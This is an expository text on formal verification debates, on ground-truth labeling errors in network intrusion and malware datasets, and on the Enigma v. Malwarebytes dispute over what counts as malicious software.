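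Such results used to take a great deal of work. The proof of seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. CompCert, a compiler proven to produce machine code that does what the source code prescribes, took six person-years and some 100,000 lines of proof.

Ammann expects AI to remove most of this cost and cites Bursuc and colleagues' *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). *A benchmark for vericoding* tested language models on 12,504 formal specifications, asking for programs with proofs that they meet the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. AI has become much better at writing proofs since then. But the models were given the specifications and did not have to write them.

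In the call, Ammann also estimates what success would be worth. Ammann puts the worldwide cost of cyberattacks at several trillion pounds a year and the pure cyber share at 30–40%, which would make a robust defense worth at least a trillion pounds a year. The percentage is rough because it relies on industry reports by Google Cloud and Verizon that mainly count break-ins. Applying it to money assumes that a break-in through a software flaw costs about as much, on average, as one that starts with a deceptive email.

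The definition also shifts between the claim and the estimate. When Ammann defines pure cyber, four things fall outside it:

- social engineering, in which the attacker tricks a person
- misconfiguration, such as a database that an administrator has left open to the internet
- supply-chain compromise, in which the attacker tampers with software before the customer receives it
- physical side channels, such as a key that leaks through a chip's power use

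The 30–40% estimate leaves out phishing, social engineering and supply-chain compromise, but Ammann doesn't mention misconfiguration there. If misconfigured systems account for part of that share, proofs about code would prevent less than the estimate suggests.

Ammann doesn't claim that a proof settles everything, even inside the domain. The call warns that the specification may be incomplete, the threat model (the list of what an attacker is assumed able to do) may omit real attack routes, and assumptions about the underlying hardware and software may fail in use. ARIA is therefore also paying for an independent team of attackers. Each project works in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for attacks, and one for reviewing what the attackers found. The attackers can watch the work throughout. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can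 look for missing clauses too.

ARIA planned to fund three to six building teams with a budget of £20 million. By October 2026, the programme that Ammann directs was backing eight projects with £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. A second round of proposals closed on October 31, with decisions due on November 30, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Some of the call's suggested targets need an access policy as an input. One is a verified control plane for private networks, which would determine which devices may connect to each other.

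### Dickson's objection and Omohundro's reply

The main objection to relying on such proofs, made in Dickson's 2024 essay, is that they show that a program meets its specification, not that the specification matches the world. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would leave the other four-fifths. Similarly, if 30–40% of the cost of attacks is pure cyber, as Ammann estimates, flawless proofs about code would still leave 60–70% of that cost.

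Another of Dickson's points applies even where every input is digital. Someone who receives a proof that an online service is safe has no simple way to confirm that the service is running the program in the proof. A company that installs verified software on its own machines can check the proof against the files it installs, though it still has to trust the hardware.

Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe systems with Tegmark, accepted most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. In reply to the common objection that the halting problem makes software impossible to verify in general, he said that engineers only need to verify the systems they build, which they can design to be verifiable. For example, if a programmer gives every loop a fixed limit, such as 100 repetitions, a checker can confirm that the program halts.

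This is a good answer to the undecidability results of Cohen and Rice, which concern programs that somebody else may have written to defeat the checker. It helps less with software that already exists, and Omohundro expects a difficult period in which older systems remain open to attack. In its call, ARIA favors components that can protect an older system without a complete redesign. Better design also cannot supply a fact that is missing from the record.

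Some of the disagreement came from the two sides having different specifications in mind. Dickson took a safe DNA synthesizer to be one that can't produce anything harmful, and argued that a proof would require simulating whole human bodies for years. A reader objected that Dalrymple and colleagues had asked for something narrower, a machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. That proof is feasible because the synthesizer only has to compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, which requires no model of the human body. But biologists have to write the list, and a dangerous virus that nobody has thought of won't be on it, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the machine does no harm.

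Some advocates of formal methods have since adopted part of Dickson's argument and treat verified components as one layer of defense among several. Omohundro hopes to secure more, including "social mechanisms" that manipulation cannot defeat. That goes well beyond Ammann's call, which excludes social engineering, and would require an exact definition of manipulation.

Omohundro and Ammann have the better argument about attacks like Heartbleed and the libssh bypass. The programs did things their designers would have rejected at once, and an engineer could have written down the missing requirement without knowing anything about the attacker. Dickson's objection is decisive when a caller persuades a help desk to reset someone else's password, because the server then correctly accepts the new password from the wrong person.

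The BitLocker attacks are harder to classify. They fit Ammann's definition of pure cyber because the attackers' commands traveled as bits through wires. But BitLocker did what its designers intended, so proving it correct would not have hindered the attackers. A company could add its own requirement, for example that nobody can encrypt a disk until two administrators have approved it, and prove that its computers enforce this. An attacker would then need two stolen administrator accounts instead of one.

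## Labeling network traffic as attack or normal

An online shop has to let strangers connect to its servers, and it can't tell in advance which of them mean harm. But it can use an *intrusion detection system*, a program or device that watches the traffic and raises an alarm for somebody to act on when something looks wrong. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, distinguishes signature-based systems, which flag known attack patterns, from anomaly-based systems, which flag departures from what is usual on a network.

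To train or test a detector, researchers need traffic already labeled as attack or normal. They treat these labels, called the *ground truth*, as correct. In most datasets, each label applies to a *flow*, a summary of one exchange between two machines that gives their addresses and ports, the start time, the duration and the number of bytes. Dataset makers get the labels by staging attacks on a test network, having analysts read real traffic, or running another detection tool over it.

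### One port scan from three senders

In a port scan, the sender tries to connect to one port after another on a machine. An open port accepts, a closed port usually refuses, and a firewall may leave the request unanswered. After a thousand requests, the sender has a list of the services the machine offers.

Three senders could use Nmap, a free scanning program, to send a company the same thousand requests on different nights: a criminal looking for a way in, a university group counting outdated servers around the world, and an auditor working for the company. Apart from the time and the sender's address, the packets can be identical.

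| Sender | Means harm? | Has the company's permission? | Does damage by scanning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Yes | No | No |
| University group | No | No | No |
| Auditor | No | Yes | No |

The number of attacks depends on how "attack" is defined. If it means a scan with harmful intent, only the criminal's scan on Monday counts. If it means a scan without permission, the university's scan on Tuesday counts too. If it means a scan that causes damage, there were no attacks. The record doesn't show the criminal's intent, and people who know all the facts still disagree about whether the university's scan was an attack.

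The sender's address helps in labeling a scan, because an auditor can announce their address in advance and a research group can publish its own. But a criminal who has broken into a university server may scan from it, and the address will then match the one the research group published.

In *Analyzing Root Causes of Intrusion Detection False-Negatives*, Ficke, Schweitzer and colleagues (2019) describe Nmap scans as "not inherently malicious" but often used by attackers, so they don't count it as a failure when the detector they are testing ignores one. They also note that two detectors can treat the same network sweep differently: one built to catch misuse may flag it, while an anomaly detector that regularly sees similar sweeps may treat it as normal.

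A single request from a scan looks just like a request from a customer. Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2020), in *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods*, call this kind of attack collective, because the events are malicious together but not individually. Whoever labels one flow from a scan therefore has to look at the other flows too.

### Staging attacks and labeling by schedule

The staged approach goes back to 1998 and 1999, when MIT's Lincoln Laboratory evaluated intrusion detectors for DARPA. The laboratory built a network that imitated the traffic of an Air Force base, launched attacks at recorded times, and scored each detector on the attacks it found. In a 2000 critique, John McHugh objected that the laboratory had not shown that its artificial background traffic resembled real traffic, or that its mix of attacks was realistic. Researchers kept using datasets derived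 from these evaluations for many years.

According to *Datasets are not Enough* (Guerra, Catania and Veas, 2021), staging is still the most widely accepted way to get labels. It is cheap, exposes nobody's private data, and scales to millions of flows. It also avoids having to infer intent, because the people who launch a scan know why they did.

However, an "attack" label produced this way means only that the flow ran between a machine playing the attacker and a machine playing the victim during the time set aside for the attack. A computer can check that exactly, but the dataset's users want to know whether the flow was malicious, which is not always the same thing.

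The most closely examined case is CIC-IDS-2017, a dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity with more than 2.8 million flows in 15 classes. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen reviewed the raw packets and the source code of the tool that had turned them into flows in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021).

The tool that divided the traffic into flows mishandled TCP, the protocol that carries most web and e-mail traffic. A TCP connection ends only when both sides have sent a closing message, but the tool ended the flow at the first one. The last few packets then became a separate flow with the same label as the rest of the connection. These leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset. They could also make the tool swap the sender and receiver of the next flow. Because the labels depended on the direction of the flow, some attack flows were labeled as normal.

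Engelen and colleagues also found that flows were labeled without regard to their contents. Most of the flows labeled as password guessing against a website carried no data from the attacker. After the TCP error was fixed, this class had 1,365 flows, and only 151 contained any part of an attack. Another class came from a botnet, a group of hijacked computers that take orders from a controller. The controller rejected two out of three of their attempts to connect.

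Engelen and colleagues moved such flows into new classes marked "attempted". The counts for the individual attacks imply that this affected about 9,100 flows. Their table gives a total of 447,362, but that is exactly the number of normal flows that disappeared in the TCP repair, so it appears to be an error. They made an exception for port scans because these can work with connection requests alone, unlike password guessing, which requires the attacker to send passwords. They rebuilt or relabeled more than 20% of the original flows.

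Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the audit to the successor dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS-2018. They found undocumented errors in how the makers had launched the attacks, computed the flow statistics, described the data and assigned the labels. Nobody had published the labeling logic, so Liu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from the data. They released a corrected version of the dataset and recommended that every new dataset come with its labeling logic.

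Other datasets have similar problems. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) examined seven popular datasets with more than 65 classes of attack and found questionable design choices in all seven. They grouped flows that had nearly the same size and destination port, picked a random example from each group, and located its packets in the original recording. They then answered six questions about each example, including whether the label described what the packets did.

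The audit also covered 38 research papers, most from leading conferences, that used these datasets. Flood and colleagues found that almost all the papers relied on wrong or unclear labels, and in all but a few they found no sign that the researchers had looked at the raw packets. Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues likewise write in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset* that practitioners often take labels as ground truth and rarely verify them. Some of the wrong labels distort detectors' scores.

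### Clerical errors and arguable labels

Some of the faults these audits found are clerical, such as the flows with sender and receiver swapped. Anyone who saw the packets and the attack schedule would agree that the label was wrong. *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (Flood, 2025), a thesis that details the seven-dataset audit, reports more examples. In CSE-CIC-IDS-2018, whole phases of a staged break-in are labeled as normal. In CTU-13, a dataset of botnet traffic, some operating system updates are labeled as malicious adware.

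Other labels depend on what "attack" means. A hijacked computer may try to reach its controller and have the connection refused. Engelen and colleagues think it is wrong to label that flow an attack if the detector examines each flow separately, because the flow itself contains nothing malicious. But CISA's definition of an attack includes failed attempts, so it would cover this flow. A company trying to find its infected computers would also want an alarm.

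The same question arises with DoS Hulk, the largest attack class in the original CIC-IDS-2017, with about 230,000 flows. The attack is supposed to overload a web server by making it keep each connection open for about two minutes. The version used in the dataset asked the server to close each connection instead, which made the attack ineffective. These flows are attacks only if the label refers to the intent behind the traffic rather than its effect.

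In CIC-IDS-2017, all 158,842 port-scan flows are labeled as attacks, and software that imitates ordinary users generated the normal traffic, so the normal class includes no scans by a company's auditors. If a detector trained on this data flags such a scan, the alarm is consistent with the training labels, but the company may still consider it a mistake.

Background traffic can be normal or part of an attack. Computers constantly use DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address for a name such as example.com, and labeling a lookup correctly requires knowing what it was for. In the ToN_IoT dataset, 55% of the working flows in the denial-of-service class are DNS lookups that, according to Flood, have nothing to do with the attack, so labeling them as attacks is a clerical error. But when Flood tried an automatic check that treated traffic to common background services as possibly mislabeled,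 it wrongly flagged about 20% of the cases in CTU-13, because the bots there used DNS maliciously.

Clerical errors need a corrected release of the dataset. For arguable labels, the dataset's makers can record intent and effect separately, so that users can choose the definition that suits their purpose. The "attempted" classes do this for one kind of case. Flood also recommends marking failed attacks as failures. None of the 38 papers appeared to recognize that the data contained failed attacks.

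### Having analysts read the traffic

Staged data contains only the attacks its makers thought of, run against a network simpler than a real one. Analysts can instead label recordings of a working network, which include real attackers and the odd but legitimate things employees do. Guerra and colleagues note that someone labeling a dataset can spend as long as necessary on a doubtful case, while a detector in use has to keep up with the traffic.

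At ten seconds per flow, labeling a dataset the size of CIC-IDS-2017 would take one person more than four working years. Few people are qualified to do it, so researchers can't crowdsource the work as they can with photographs of cats and dogs. Encryption hides the contents of much of the traffic, and privacy rules make it hard to publish the rest. Goldschmidt and Chudá add that even experts may struggle to verify the ground truth, that something abnormal on one network can be normal on another, and that a benign sample may later become malicious.

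An analyst can recognize a port scan within seconds but can't tell its purpose from the packets. To judge Wednesday's scan, the analyst has to know about the audit or ask someone who does. Questions like this come up all day in a company's security operations center, the team that reviews alarms and decides which ones to pursue.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in such centers and interviewed 21. Respondents confirmed that their tools produce many false alarms, but the interviews showed that most of these were *benign triggers*, alarms that fire correctly on activity with a legitimate explanation. For example, a tool that reports "port scan from this address" during the auditor's scan is correct, and the report is a false alarm only if it is supposed to mean "attack".

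Benign triggers therefore need a different fix from ordinary false alarms. If a tool reports a scan that didn't happen, its maker should fix the detection rule. The rule is working if the tool reports the auditor's scan, and the company needs to configure the tool to expect the audit or tell the analyst about it. A dataset that labels both cases "false positive" doesn't distinguish them.

The logs of one operations center give an idea of how common benign triggers are, which interviews with 21 people can't establish. The center recorded about 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022. About 49% were benign triggers, 27% came from attempted attacks that didn't compromise anything, and only about 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. The other 24% had no known cause, even though the center had access to the organization's own staff and records. Someone labeling the same traffic from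 outside would presumably be able to explain fewer alerts.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) found that analysts were often right about which alarms were true threats but had great difficulty giving accurate, evidence-based justifications. If a dataset records only the label, a later reviewer who disagrees with it has nothing to check. The analyst may have remembered a similar case or recognized the address, and that information may be gone by the time somebody asks.

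### Letting another tool label

Running an existing detector over recorded traffic is the fastest of the three methods. The tool applies the same rules to every flow and can label real traffic in any quantity. However, the labels include all of the tool's mistakes, and a new detector trained on those labels learns to repeat them.

Ficke and colleagues ran Snort, a popular signature-based detector, with its default rules on a dataset of staged attacks. The attacks included SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form on a website. Snort raised alerts on four of the 62 SQL injections marked in the dataset. Those alerts reported an unusual number of small packets and nothing that indicated an injection.

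If the dataset's makers had used Snort for labeling, they would have marked at least 58 of the 62 as normal. A better detector that caught all 62 would then have had at least 58 correct detections counted as false alarms. For another attack, on a well-known flaw in Windows, Snort had several rules but none fired, while the default rules of Suricata, a similar tool, produced an alert that named the flaw. With this method, the ground truth can therefore depend on which tool the labelers use.

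Taking a vote among several tools helps when they make different mistakes, but not when they all lack a rule for the same attack. Disagreements between a tool and the existing labels are still worth investigating, because the labels may be wrong. Ficke and colleagues found that the makers of the same dataset had described e-mailing a malicious PDF to a user but had never labeled that traffic as an attack.

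Anomaly detectors learn a profile of normal traffic and report deviations from it, so they don't depend on a list of known attacks and may flag new ones. But the network's operators need to know whether a deviation is an attack, which the detector doesn't determine. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) describes a "semantic gap" between a detector's output and what it means to operators, and gives this as one reason companies rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions despite extensive academic research.

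How unusual traffic is doesn't reliably show whether it is an attack. An auditor's yearly scan is highly unusual but legitimate. Criminals may scan a public web server so often that their scans are part of its normal traffic, and a detector trained on that traffic would not flag them. Better statistics can give a more accurate estimate of how unusual a scan is, but whether the scan was authorized depends on facts outside the traffic data, such as the auditor's contract.

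### "Unknown" and "suspicious" as labels

Not every flow in CIDDS-001, a dataset from Coburg University in Germany, is labeled as either attack or normal. Ring, Wunderlich and Grüdl (2017), in *Technical Report CIDDS-001 data set*, describe a simulated small business with office computers, servers and scripts that imitate employees. They recorded nearly 32 million flows over four weeks and carried out 92 attacks, 32 of them port scans.

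About 31 million of the flows stayed inside the simulated business, where the makers controlled every machine. There, they labeled the flows of their own attacks by time, origin and target, and everything else as normal. But they had also put a server on the open internet, and it received about 0.7 million flows, some of them from complete strangers. They labeled that traffic with four rules:

- Traffic to or from the simulated business is normal, because the makers launched no attacks on the server from there.
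- Traffic to or from three outside machines that the makers used only for attacks belongs to an attack.
- Other traffic to ports 80 and 443 is *unknown*. The server had a public website on these ports, so the sender could be a visitor or an intruder.
- Everything else is *suspicious*, because the server offered the public no other services.

Of the two extra classes, "unknown" means that a fact is missing, while "suspicious" means there is a reason for doubt, because a stranger had no obvious business on that port. Traffic from a university survey or from someone who mistyped an address would be labeled suspicious along with traffic from criminals. The rules apply to each flow separately, so a stranger's scan of ports 22 and 80 would be labeled half suspicious and half unknown.

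Later users have not always kept these distinctions. In *Machine Learning for Network-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Carneiro, Oliveira and colleagues (2021) converted "suspicious", "unknown" and "victim" into "attack" to train detectors on two classes. The detectors scored nearly 100% on every measure. Carneiro and colleagues found these results too good to be credible, partly blamed the uncertain labels, and recommended using the dataset's attack-type field instead.

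That field is reliable for the attacks the makers staged, but Ring and colleagues left it blank for unknown and suspicious flows as well as for normal ones. Anyone who reads a blank as "no attack" therefore treats every doubtful flow as normal. To avoid both this mistake and the opposite one of treating them all as attacks, users can leave the doubtful flows out of training and report separately how many of them the detector flags.

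The dataset needs the two extra classes only for traffic from the real internet, where its makers didn't know who was sending or why, so it would be unfair to call them a defect. A company that labels its own traffic will usually lack the same information.

### A labeling procedure

A team that has to label network traffic can avoid most of these problems by working in the following order.

1. *Define the label before looking at the traffic.* Record separately what happened (such as a port scan), whether the sender had permission, what is known about the purpose, and whether the action succeeded. Then write a rule that derives "attack" or "normal" from these fields. If the definition changes later, the team can apply a new rule without going through the traffic again.

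2. *Label events as well as flows.* Give all the flows of one scan the same event number, as Ring and colleagues did for their staged attacks. Keep the raw packets, or at least a way to find them. Use a clock that doesn't change for summer time, since the switch left an hour's gap in the CIDDS-001 recording.

3. *Record where each label came from.* For a staged attack, this means the schedule and the labeling code. For a tool, it means the version and the set of rules. An analyst should write down the evidence while making the decision, along with the date, because new facts may change the verdict.

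4. *Check a sample against the packets.* Take examples from every class, including the normal one, and from every group of similar flows within a class. A random sample of the whole dataset would mostly contain the commonest traffic and could miss a small class in which every label is wrong.

5. *Use a third class when a necessary fact is missing and nobody can obtain it.* Call it "undetermined" and note which fact is missing. Don't use it for cases where the facts are known and people disagree, because those need a decision.

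6. *Have two people label part of the traffic independently.* When they disagree, they should first compare what each of them knew. If one had a fact that the other lacked, they add it to the record and label the case again. If they still disagree, a person chosen in advance decides, writes down the reason and adds it to the rule. The team then relabels earlier cases of the same kind and keeps both original answers, so that others can see how often the labelers disagreed.

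Suppose the company with the three scans has defined an attack as any action by someone who means harm. Two analysts label the scans. One marks Wednesday's scan as an attack because nobody had told them about the audit. The other shows them the auditor's contract, which lists the address and the dates, and they agree to label the scan "normal".

Monday's scan came from a rented server, and the hosting company won't say who rented it. The analysts record an unauthorized port scan and mark its purpose as undetermined. Nine days later, someone using the same IP address tries a list of stolen passwords on the company's mail server. The analysts change Monday's label to "attack" and note the date and the new evidence.

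The two analysts disagree about how to label Tuesday's scan. Both have read the university's web page about its survey and believe it. One considers the scan normal because the researchers mean no harm. The other argues that the company never agreed to be scanned and that the definition should cover that. The head of security decides that scans from a published research address count as normal as long as they only request connections, and adds this to the rule. The following month, another university's scanner also tries the password "admin" on every login page it finds, so under the new rule its address isn't enough for the analysts to label the scan normal.

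## Labeling software as malicious

An analyst who wonders about a port scan can ask the auditor. Someone who collects a million programs for research can't ask each author what the program is for. Most researchers turn instead to VirusTotal, a website owned by Google that scans an uploaded file with about 70 antivirus engines. An engine is the part of an antivirus product that inspects a file and decides whether to flag it. VirusTotal lists the verdicts and leaves the conclusion to the user, who usually picks a threshold t and applies this rule:

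*label(file) = malicious if at least t engines flag the file, and benign otherwise*

A computer can apply the rule exactly. But the rule replaces "malicious" with "at least t companies' products flag this today", and each company has its own criteria for what to flag.

### How steady the votes are

*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 research papers that relied on VirusTotal. In 50 of them, the researchers labeled a file malicious if a single engine flagged it. Another nine papers used a threshold between one and five engines, and 15 used five or more. In ten papers, the researchers trusted only a few reputable engines, but they had no clear criterion for choosing them and their choices differed. For example, only two of the five engines used in one paper were on another paper's list. In 104 of the 115 papers,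 the researchers looked up the verdicts once and never checked whether they changed.

To find out how much a verdict depends on the date of the scan, Zhu and colleagues took 14,423 Windows programs that were new to VirusTotal on August 31, 2018. About half were flagged by at least one engine that day. The researchers had 65 engines rescan every file daily for more than a year and recorded about 2.5 million changes of verdict. More than half of these came in pairs, with an engine changing its verdict and reversing it a day later. Fewer than 10% of the files kept the same verdict from every engine throughout. Engine updates explain most of the changes, but in about 15% of them the engine's version number and update date had not changed, and the researchers could not explain the new verdict.

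Waiting a few weeks for the verdicts to settle did little to stabilize labels. It helped more to set a threshold, the minimum number of engines that must flag a file before it is labeled malicious. Zhu and colleagues found that labels were fairly stable for thresholds from 2 to 39. For example, if 30 engines flag a file on Monday and 28 on Tuesday, the file is labeled malicious on both days under any threshold up to 28. A single engine's mistake can change the label of a harmless file if the threshold is one, while at a threshold of 40 the label of a well-known virus can change whenever a few engines update.

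Because a stable label can still be wrong, Zhu and colleagues built a set of 356 files that they knew to be malicious or harmless. They made 120 malicious files by obfuscating four known ransomware programs, which means rewriting the code so that it is hard to read but does the same thing, and ran each one to confirm that it still worked. Of the 236 harmless files, they obfuscated 80 with the same tools. Thresholds between 2 and 15 worked well when the harmless files were not obfuscated. When they were, it was very hard to keep false alarms below 10% of the flagged files without missing about half of the malware. Some engines apparently reacted to the obfuscation, which honest companies also use to protect their code from copying. The malware was all ransomware, so other kinds may give different results.

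Using a threshold also assumes that the engines are independent, and many are not. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines with nearly identical verdicts, and engines whose verdicts regularly followed those of others. This doesn't prove copying, because two companies may react at different speeds to the same outside blacklist. One group consisted of five engines (GData, BitDefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan), so under a threshold of five it could get a file labeled malicious even if no other engine flagged it.

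The main experiment covered only Windows programs. *Re-measuring the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported new measurements from millions of samples. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites both studies as evidence that engines differ in how they detect malware and maintain their lists of known threats.

### How recent datasets choose their labels

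Makers of newer datasets have responded to some of these findings. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 3.2 million Windows, Android, Linux and PDF files. It labels a file benign if no engine flags it in a scan at least 30 days after it first reached VirusTotal. It labels a file malicious if at least five engines with no known relationship to each other flag it, so engines that share a license, an owner or public data don't count separately. It excludes files that meet neither standard.

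The wait matters because engines often miss new malware. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 files that no engine flagged at first but that later met their test for malware. They keep these files as a separate "challenge" set for testing detectors.

The dataset in *MH-1M* (Bragança, Kreutz and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.34 million Android apps and includes their VirusTotal reports, so users can decide how many flags an app needs to be labeled malware. As a guide, Bragança and colleagues write that one or two flags may be a false alarm, while eight or more generally indicate real malware.

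For macOS programs, *MALET & Katalina* (Attigah and Igbe, 2026) counts a file as malicious if at least five engines flag it. It labels the 44,457 files with no flags "undetected" rather than benign. It then marks 25,835 of these as benign with high confidence, using evidence such as a trusted publisher's signature or a record that the program passed notarization, Apple's automated malware check. This evidence is not conclusive. The paper describes a password-stealing program that passed notarization in July 2025 and that 19 engines had flagged by late September.

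They also found 2,890 undetected files whose internal structure matched that of files in the malicious set. One matching pair was two versions of a fake perfume shop app that attackers had distributed while posing as Google recruiters. Fourteen engines flagged the version for newer Macs, but every engine missed the version for Intel Macs. Matching structure is weaker evidence for the other files, because some of the files they match may be harmless programs flagged by mistake.

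Waiting longer wouldn't catch everything either. Attigah and Igbe report that a program associated with the Lazarus Group, hackers linked to North Korea, was on VirusTotal for more than 15 months before any engine flagged it. It would have been labeled benign under a 30-day rule.

Bai and colleagues relied on analysts' reports instead of counting votes from antivirus engines. They gathered 8,172 samples of Android malware from 276 published reports in which analysts describe a program and name its family, a group of related malicious programs. An analyst had judged every file in the set to be malware, so the set can be used to find missed malware but not false alarms. Kaspersky's engine had scanned 250 of the samples and found nothing malicious. Only three engines flagged one sample from the Necro family, and none flagged at least one sample from the Gigabud family.

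Most of Bai and colleagues' study tests family names, where engines do worse. Two popular tools, AVClass2 and ClarAVy, combine the names that different engines give a sample. Both tools named 7,243 of the samples, and for about 25% of these they agreed with each other but not with the analysts. Agreement between tools is therefore weak evidence that a name is correct when both draw on the same engines. Some of these conflicts may be differences in naming, though, and analysts also disagree with each other. Kaspersky put one sample in a family called Youzicheng, while IBM called it Cookiethief. The researchers dropped such samples when they could not settle the name.

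Shared mistakes also harm a classifier's training more than random ones. Bai and colleagues trained a classifier on ClarAVy's labels, and it agreed with the analysts on 62% of samples. They then replaced some of the analysts' labels with random wrong names, matching ClarAVy's error rate, and the classifier trained on those labels agreed with the analysts on 88%. Random errors tend to cancel out during training, but a classifier can learn a consistent error.

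### A file with three flags

Suppose a small firm sells a program that lets its technicians control customers' computers over the internet. It offers versions for Windows, Android and macOS. Three of 65 antivirus engines flag each version, and two of the three use scanning software from the same supplier. The verdicts have not changed three months later.

| Rule | Label for the firm's program |
|---|---|
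| At least one engine | Malicious |
| At least five engines | Benign |
| At least half of the engines | Benign |
| EMBER2024 | Left out, since it has some flags but fewer than five |
| MH-1M with a threshold of three | Malicious |
| MH-1M with a threshold of four | Benign |
| MALET | Left out |
| AndroTruth | Depends on whether an analyst's report names it as malware, whatever the number of flags |

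The program and the verdicts are the same in every row. If the researcher counts engines from one supplier as a single vote, the program has only two votes and is also labeled benign under a threshold of three.

Leaving out doubtful files keeps many wrong labels out of the training data. But it also means that detectors aren't tested on these files, which companies will encounter when they use the detectors. A high score on EMBER2024's ordinary test set reflects performance only on files that either no engine or at least five unrelated engines flagged.

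### Adware, remote control and hacking tools

A file may have few flags because it is new or well disguised, or because the companies know what the program does but disagree about whether to call it malicious.

A technician can use a remote-administration tool to repair a customer's computer, and a swindler who has talked a pensioner into installing the same tool can use it to empty a bank account. The file is identical in both cases, so scanning it with any number of antivirus engines cannot determine whether the tool is being used for repair or theft.

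*Hacking tools* raise the same problem. Security testers use Cobalt Strike and Sliver to imitate attacks for clients, and criminals use both for real attacks. Attigah and Igbe's malicious set includes copies of both. About 2.7% of the set is hacking tools, and another 7.8% is grayware, a loose name for programs that are annoying or risky without being clearly malicious. A detector trained on this set learns to treat all of these programs like ransomware. That may suit a bank that wants none of them on its cashiers' computers, but not a security testing firm.

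*Adware* shows advertisements and often collects data about the user's habits to choose them. It frequently comes with a free game or media player that the advertisements pay for. The user has usually accepted terms that allow it, but few people read those terms, so even someone who knows all the facts may be unsure whether the user consented.

Antivirus companies often classify such software separately, as *potentially unwanted programs* (PUPs). A scanner may still block a PUP by default, but the user can choose to keep it.

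### One vendor's criteria

Malwarebytes, a US antivirus company, published new criteria for potentially unwanted programs (PUPs) in October 2016. The dissent in the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2023) reproduces them. The table lists shortened versions of the eight criteria, with the part of each that a program could check.

| Criterion | What a program could check | What somebody has to decide |
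|---|---|---|
| Obtrusive or misleading advertising, branding or search practices | How many pop-ups appear in an hour | Whether they mislead |
| Excessive or deceptive bundling with other software | Whether the installer adds other programs unless the user unticks a box | How much is excessive |
| Aggressive or deceptive behavior, especially around payment | How often the program asks for money | Whether its claims are deceptive |
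| Unnecessary or deceptive changes to system settings | Which settings change | Whether the changes are necessary |
| Difficulty of removal | Whether files remain after the uninstaller has run | How much trouble is acceptable |
| Mostly negative user feedback | The share of bad ratings on a chosen site | Which site to use and whether its ratings are honest |
| Worse user experience | Whether the computer slows down | Whether users would mind |
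| Other practices commonly regarded as unwanted | Nothing until somebody lists the practices | Which practices belong on the list |

The criteria for removal and user feedback come closest to exact tests. For example, the company could require that uninstallers leave no files behind, and a computer could then check every program in the same way. Applying words such as "excessive" and "unnecessary" requires either a numerical limit or a person's judgment.

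Even if all eight criteria were exact, they would not be enough to reproduce Malwarebytes' labels. The company said that these were only some of its criteria, and that it also lists questionable programs that don't fit them neatly because "we use our judgment". It reserved the right to change the criteria without notice, so a PUP (potentially unwanted program) label from Malwarebytes is hard to interpret without knowing its date.

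### Enigma v. Malwarebytes

The new criteria led to a lawsuit over whether such a label can be false. Enigma Software sells security programs that compete with those of Malwarebytes. Malwarebytes' scanner had not flagged Enigma's programs for eight years, but on October 5, 2016, it began to flag two of them, SpyHunter 4 and RegHunter 2, as PUPs and "threats", and to quarantine them so that they would not run. Malwarebytes said they were scareware, which presents harmless files and browser cookies in an alarming way to persuade users that something is wrong. Enigma said Malwarebytes was retaliating against it. Enigma was already suing Bleeping Computer, a review website that it accused of steering readers to Malwarebytes for commissions, and had demanded documents from Malwarebytes for that case.

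Enigma sued Malwarebytes two days after the change. In December, Enigma released an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' software. Malwarebytes then began blocking Enigma's web addresses with the message "Malicious Website Blocked", but later stopped.

The case moved from New York to a federal court in California, which dismissed it in 2017. The court relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law that protects companies when they block material they consider objectionable. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the dismissal, ruling that the law doesn't protect companies when they block material to hurt a competitor. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

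The California court then dismissed the suit again on a different ground. Enigma's main claim was false advertising under the Lanham Act, which requires a false statement of fact, and the court held that Malwarebytes' labels were opinions. Enigma appealed, and in June 2023 two of three judges at the Ninth Circuit held that "malicious" and "threat" could be statements of fact. All three agreed that "potentially unwanted program" could not be.

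Judge Clifton wrote for the majority that Enigma's products either contain malicious files and threaten users' computers or they don't. The words "malicious" and "threat" might be vague elsewhere, but customers who see them in a security product will take them to mean malware. Some of Enigma's customers had read them that way and written to ask why their software was an "infection". Calling software malware implies that somebody created it to gain unauthorized access to a computer for "some nefarious purpose". The majority thought a court could determine this objectively. The judges added that they were not experts in cybersecurity, but Enigma had claimed that the words have an accepted meaning in the field, and at this early stage a court has to assume that plausible claims of fact are true.

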